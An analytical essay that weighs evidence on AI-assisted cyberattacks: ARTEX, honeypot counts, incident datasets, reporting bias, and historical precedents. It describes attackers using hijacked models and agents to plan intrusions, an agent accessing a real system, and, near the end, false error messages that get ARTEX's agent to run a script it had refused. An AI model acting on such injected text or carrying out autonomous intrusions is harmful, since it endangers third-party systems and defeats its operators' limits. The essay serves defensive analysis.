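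ARTEX's developer said that it was for authorised tests within agreed limits. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that he denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The design somewhat weakens this defence, because a tool for authorised tests should at least refuse to run commands against systems outside the agreed limits, and ARTEX doesn't. Criminals could have removed such a check from their own copies, but the least skilled would have had to work out how, and the check would still have protected bystanders from honest testers' mistakes.

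Withdrawing ARTEX's code after its release was unlikely to achieve much, because its licence, the AGPL, lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, and a paid edition is also on sale. The more important decision comes before the first release, when a developer could give a new framework to known security companies for a few months and publish it once defenders have learned how it behaves. That would delay access for honest users without the right connections, and somebody might leak the code anyway. But ARTEX was used in real attacks about a month after its first release, so even a short delay would have given defenders more warning.

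## How common the pattern is and whether it is new

No one has published a count of attacks that use AI software as both tool and target. The available figures are counts of exposed servers, requests to decoys, break-ins that security companies investigated, and news reports. None comes from a random sample of attacks.

### What each kind of count misses

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four Ollama honeypots that received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses between late June and late September 2026. A typical address sent two or three requests, but one sent 63,690 to a single honeypot, more than a fifth of the total. The number of requests therefore depends more on a few persistent clients than on the number of attackers. About 79% of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its version.

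People may well be using open servers to plan attacks on third parties, but only rarely. Zenity, Sysdig, Symantec and Amazon all captured such attempts. Elzer and colleagues found none, probably because the decoys they studied had no model behind them. The decoys could at most repeat a phrase or do a simple sum, so an attack agent would have received no useful answers and left. Even if the decoys had been convincing, finding no cases among 2,793 addresses would be compatible with a true rate of up to one in 930 (the usual 95% limit, three divided by the number of observations). At that rate, about 12 of the 11,312 addresses that contacted Lenhard's decoys would have belonged to attack planners.

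Internet scans count machines, not attacks, and the totals depend heavily on how long the scan lasts. Elzer and colleagues cite a search engine that listed nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers at one time and a study that found 152,137 over 362 days. Most of the difference could be due to servers changing addresses. If 20,000 servers each changed address every seven weeks, a year of scanning would list about 150,000 addresses.

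Vendors' case files contain far more detail, but each vendor sees only its own customers and chooses what to publish. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a talk by Selena Larson of the email-security company Proofpoint, who called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". She described malware that didn't work and a fraud group whose phishing emails got worse after it adopted AI; some arrived blank. Attackers also used language models to write exploits for a chain of browser flaws, but the exploits often failed and were easy to notice.

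Larson's view carries some weight because it isn't alarmist, even though her employer, Proofpoint, could profit from alarm about AI. But sloppy attacks are the easiest to catch and to recognise as AI-written. If an attacker uses a model carefully, the code works and looks as if a programmer wrote it, so a vendor may never count it as an AI case. Proofpoint's files therefore probably make AI attacks look clumsier than they are.

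Academics who study criminal forums don't have the vendors' incentives. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas analysed 97,895 discussion threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025. They found that criminals used AI mainly for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, and almost never discussed using agents to run criminal services. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread, found AI in only eight of more than 1,000 events in the stages where fraudsters carry out the fraud and collect the money.

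Forums show what low-level criminals talk about, but state groups and professional gangs have little reason to discuss their methods there. Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to July 2026, the month ARTEX came out, which is still too early to cover the autumn's attacks.

Their study also shows how selecting threads by topic can mislead. A language model picked out 2,603 threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking, less than 3% of the total. Read on their own, these threads gave a misleading picture of what criminals did with AI, because other uses were much more common in random threads. Databases of AI incidents have the same problem. They contain only cases selected because of AI, so they can't show what share of all attacks involves it.

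The databases don't even count the same thing:

- The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports of the 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign, which is one incident.
- The AI Incident Database also has an entry for malicious packages on RubyGems, a site for sharing code, which researchers linked to OpenAI agents. RubyGems couldn't confirm that AI had written them.
- OECD's *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026) treats a year's rise in software flaws as one incident and includes the Hugging Face break-in in it.
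- Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) counts agents that acted without authorisation, whether or not a criminal was using them.

A tracker at MIT uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it also misses incidents that nobody submitted to the database. Adding these totals would count some cases several times.

### The AI Hacking Incidents dataset

The most useful of these collections for the present question is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which covers cyberattacks since 2023 in which published reports state or credibly suspect that the attackers used AI. Daniel Miessler, a security writer, announced it in November 2026 after a few weeks' work. It contained 289 reported attacks up to 17 November:

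| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attack work itself | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In 25 of the 92 cases in the third column, the AI ran on its own. In the other 67 it was partly autonomous.

Many of the 289 cases are not break-ins. All five cases from 2023 involve faked faces or voices, as do at least ten of the 27 from 2024. Two others from 2024 are LLMjacking cases, in which AI was the target of the theft. The totals don't separate out cases where AI was both tool and target. Counting those would require checking each entry to see whether the attacker took the AI component from a victim and then used it against somebody else.

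Of the dataset's 289 cases, 146 are graded confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. "Confirmed" means the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated that AI was used and had evidence such as recovered prompts, so one company can confirm a case by itself. Only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. Wiz applied a stricter standard to October's nine breaches at AI developer platforms, and none met it.

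A claim from a single source can still be correct. Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent had broken in, and in July trackr.live objected that nobody outside the company had verified this. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were involved.

### More attacks or more reports?

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200 reported attacks, 2.5 times as many as 2025. But an attack enters the dataset only if someone detects it, recognises the use of AI and publishes a report, and the dataset's compilers then find that report:

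reports = attacks × P(detected) × P(AI recognised) × P(published) × P(found)

If each of the four probabilities rose by 26%, the number of reports would rise about 2.5-fold (1.26⁴ ≈ 2.5) with no increase in attacks.

All four have probably risen. Investigators now know what an ARTEX attack looks like, and more companies publish what they find. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (December 2024) still described attacks on AI systems as apparently uncommon and suggested it was a good time to start collecting them. Miessler (2026) says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he built the dataset in recent weeks. He therefore had to search for older cases afterwards, and some early reports may be hard to find.

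What a few publishers choose to report can also change the totals. Of the 27 cases from 2024, five come from a joint announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft in February about state-backed groups using ChatGPT, and three come from an OpenAI report in October. Without these two publications, the 2024 count would have been almost a third lower.

The number of known incidents sometimes rises because someone checks again. *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* (Waqas, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a case in which Claude had accessed a real system, and that the discovery led to a review of 481 million test transcripts.

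The dates of reports can mislead too. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes an online discussion of "Black October", the month's run of security news. One incident, the compromise of the backup program AOMEI Backupper, had taken place between April and July. Other items were newly published flaws, which attackers had not necessarily used.

Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, takes that month's events as a sign that AI has given attackers an edge. This may be true, but one month's news is weak evidence for it. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, criticises commentators for lumping such reports together. Lawson's example is an article that combined AI agents accessing bank accounts with attacks in Japan that may have involved AI.

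The change in the third column of the table is harder to attribute to reporting. If reporting had increased equally for all cases, the share in which AI did attack work would have stayed at 16%. For reporting alone to raise it to 45%, such cases would have to have become about four times as likely to reach the dataset as cases where AI only assisted. Journalists prefer stories about autonomous attacks, and investigators now look for agents, so reporting may account for some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

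Scans support this conclusion because they don't depend on victims coming forward. The number of exposed ARTEX consoles grew so fast in the autumn that the use of attack agents must have increased, even if some of the consoles belonged to legitimate testers.

To distinguish changes in attacks from changes in reporting more precisely, researchers would have to keep their detection effort constant. They could run the same honeypots unchanged for several years and count operators instead of requests. They could also repeat Dragos's experiment with the same number of planted credentials each month and record how many of the credentials strangers use. Companies that investigate break-ins could check a random sample of their cases for AI involvement, using the same criteria every year, and publish the share that involved it.

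Insurance claims for fraudulent model bills would be another good source, since victims want their money back even when the case is unremarkable. Insurers would have to divide the number of claims by the number of customers with AI accounts. Otherwise, an increase in the number of companies using AI would look like an increase in the rate of fraud.

### The case that this is ordinary crime

Even if attacks are really increasing, they could be ordinary computer crime with new components. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August found that AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks but had not replaced familiar methods. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) expect established security controls to manage most of the danger.

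#### Old flaws

Most of the flaws are of old kinds. The attacks on LiteLLM used database injection and a test function that ran any command. Even the Hugging Face break-in had precedents. According to trackr.live, the security companies HiddenLayer and Wiz both used malicious models to run code on Hugging Face's servers in 2024. HiddenLayer stole the access token of an automated program, and Wiz got into systems shared with other customers.

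Prompt injection is a partial exception. Like database injection, it works by getting a program to treat data as instructions. LiteLLM's developers could fix their database flaw completely by keeping data and instructions apart, but a language model receives both as one text, and nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them.

#### Hijacked infrastructure

Attackers also hijacked servers and used them to attack others long before AI. The makers of Redis, a popular database, assumed that only trusted programs could reach it, much as Ray's developers did. Since 2016, Redis has by default refused outside connections when no password is set, but in 2023 a worm called P2PInfect was still taking over Redis servers and using each one to look for more.

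Attackers targeted Docker and Jenkins in similar ways. In 2020 the group TeamTNT broke into Docker systems that required no login, stole Amazon cloud credentials, mined cryptocurrency and searched for other systems without a login. Jenkins builds and installs software, so it often stores passwords for many other systems. In 2018 Check Point described a criminal who had mined over $3 million of cryptocurrency and then began targeting Jenkins servers.

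#### Misused attack tools

Cobalt Strike has been sold to security testers since 2012, and cracked copies became a favourite of ransomware gangs. The tool was also a target, and in 2016 its developer fixed a flaw that attackers were already using to take over its control servers. An attacker could pose as an infected machine and send the server a file, which it would save wherever the attacker chose.

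AI tools have followed the same course. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that ThreatBook withdrew the free version of its testing tool after attackers abused it, though independent copies remain available. Miessler's index lists 154 open-source attack frameworks. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and seven are linked to confirmed breaches. The true numbers may be higher, because victims can't always tell which framework an intruder used.

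#### Automation without AI

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues that attackers have always moved at "machine speed". In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, which is far faster than a language model operates.

Hutchins also thinks that publicity makes AI attacks seem common. Security companies and news sites spent weeks covering PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack. His view that most attackers weren't yet using generative AI may be out of date, because he published it on 3 September, before most of the autumn's breaches. Those breaches don't affect his examples of earlier automation.

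### What may be new

People who think AI has changed the pattern have three main replies: a stolen model can plan the next attack, gateways hold many keys in one place, and agents reduce the work needed to attack each target. These replies don't all concern the same meaning of "tool and target at once".

#### Planning with a stolen model

A hijacked model can use the results of one step of an attack to select the next, whereas a hijacked Redis server only runs what the attacker has written. Amazon's captures showed attackers using stolen keys to run agents that looked for more keys.

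But attackers can also buy this planning ability, and most ARTEX operators used cheap DeepSeek models. Theft saves them money and hides who they are, but it doesn't give them a new ability. An older criminal network made better use of its victims in one way. MalwareTech describes how Emotet, which had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in 2021, sent malicious emails from victims' own accounts. Later versions replied to messages the victim hadn't yet answered. Recipients were more likely to trust emails from someone they knew, and criminals can't easily buy that trust.

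The closest AI equivalent is an intruder using a company's own AI assistant, because the assistant already has access to the company's files and messages. The malware in the Nx packages used developers' coding assistants in a similar way. Such cases are more likely to be a new pattern than the theft of a key to a model that anyone can rent.

#### Keys in one place

Gateways store many keys in one place, but earlier build tools such as Jenkins did too. In January 2023, CircleCI, a company that builds customers' software in the cloud, told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. The concentration of keys in gateways is therefore a difference of degree.

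Thieves can now use stolen keys a little more directly. TeamTNT had to turn stolen cloud computing into cryptocurrency, and then into money, before it could pay for anything else. A thief with a model key can immediately run an agent against the next target.

#### Less labour per target

*BOSSAI*, a report from the security company Acronis, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents to break into more than 100 company websites. Its headline gives the cost as $50, which would be less than 50 cents per website if it covered the whole campaign.

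Agents combine some of a worm's reach with some of a skilled person's ability to adapt. Hutchins could reply that worms already needed no labour per target, but a worm repeats one attack and fails on any machine without the right flaw. A skilled person can adapt to each target but can work on only a few at a time. Agents also make Larson's errors less expensive for the attacker. If an attempt costs 20 cents and only one in a hundred succeeds, a successful break-in costs $20 on average.

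Cheap labour from AI agents is probably the biggest practical change, but it concerns AI only as a tool of attack, since an operator can run 12 agents without having stolen any of them. It contributes to attacks on AI tools only indirectly, by letting less skilled people run complicated systems that they may leave exposed. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 exposed control panels of the Cairn attack framework that were probably in malicious use. Testers who appeared legitimate had also left their panels exposed, which could put their clients at risk.

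#### The three meanings compared

| Meaning of "tool and target at once" | Earlier examples | What has few precedents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different parties attack and misuse the same kind of component | Web servers, Jenkins | Very little |
| An attacker captures a component and uses it against others | Redis and Docker worms, Emotet | The captured component helps to plan the next attack |
| Someone attacks an attack tool | The 2016 attacks on Cobalt Strike | The target's text changes what the tool decides to do |

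Some of the attacks on ARTEX also have close precedents. NebuSec's fake backup file, like the 2016 attack on Cobalt Strike, exploited how a tool handled files from its target. Traps for automated attackers date back to at least 2001, when a program called LaBrea slowed worms by answering their connections and then keeping them waiting.

It is harder to find a precedent for Baldur Security's experiment, in which false error messages got ARTEX's agent to run a script it had refused to run. A trap can stall a worm, but messages can't persuade it to change course. This is the most novel form of the pattern, and the evidence for it is a single laboratory run with one model.
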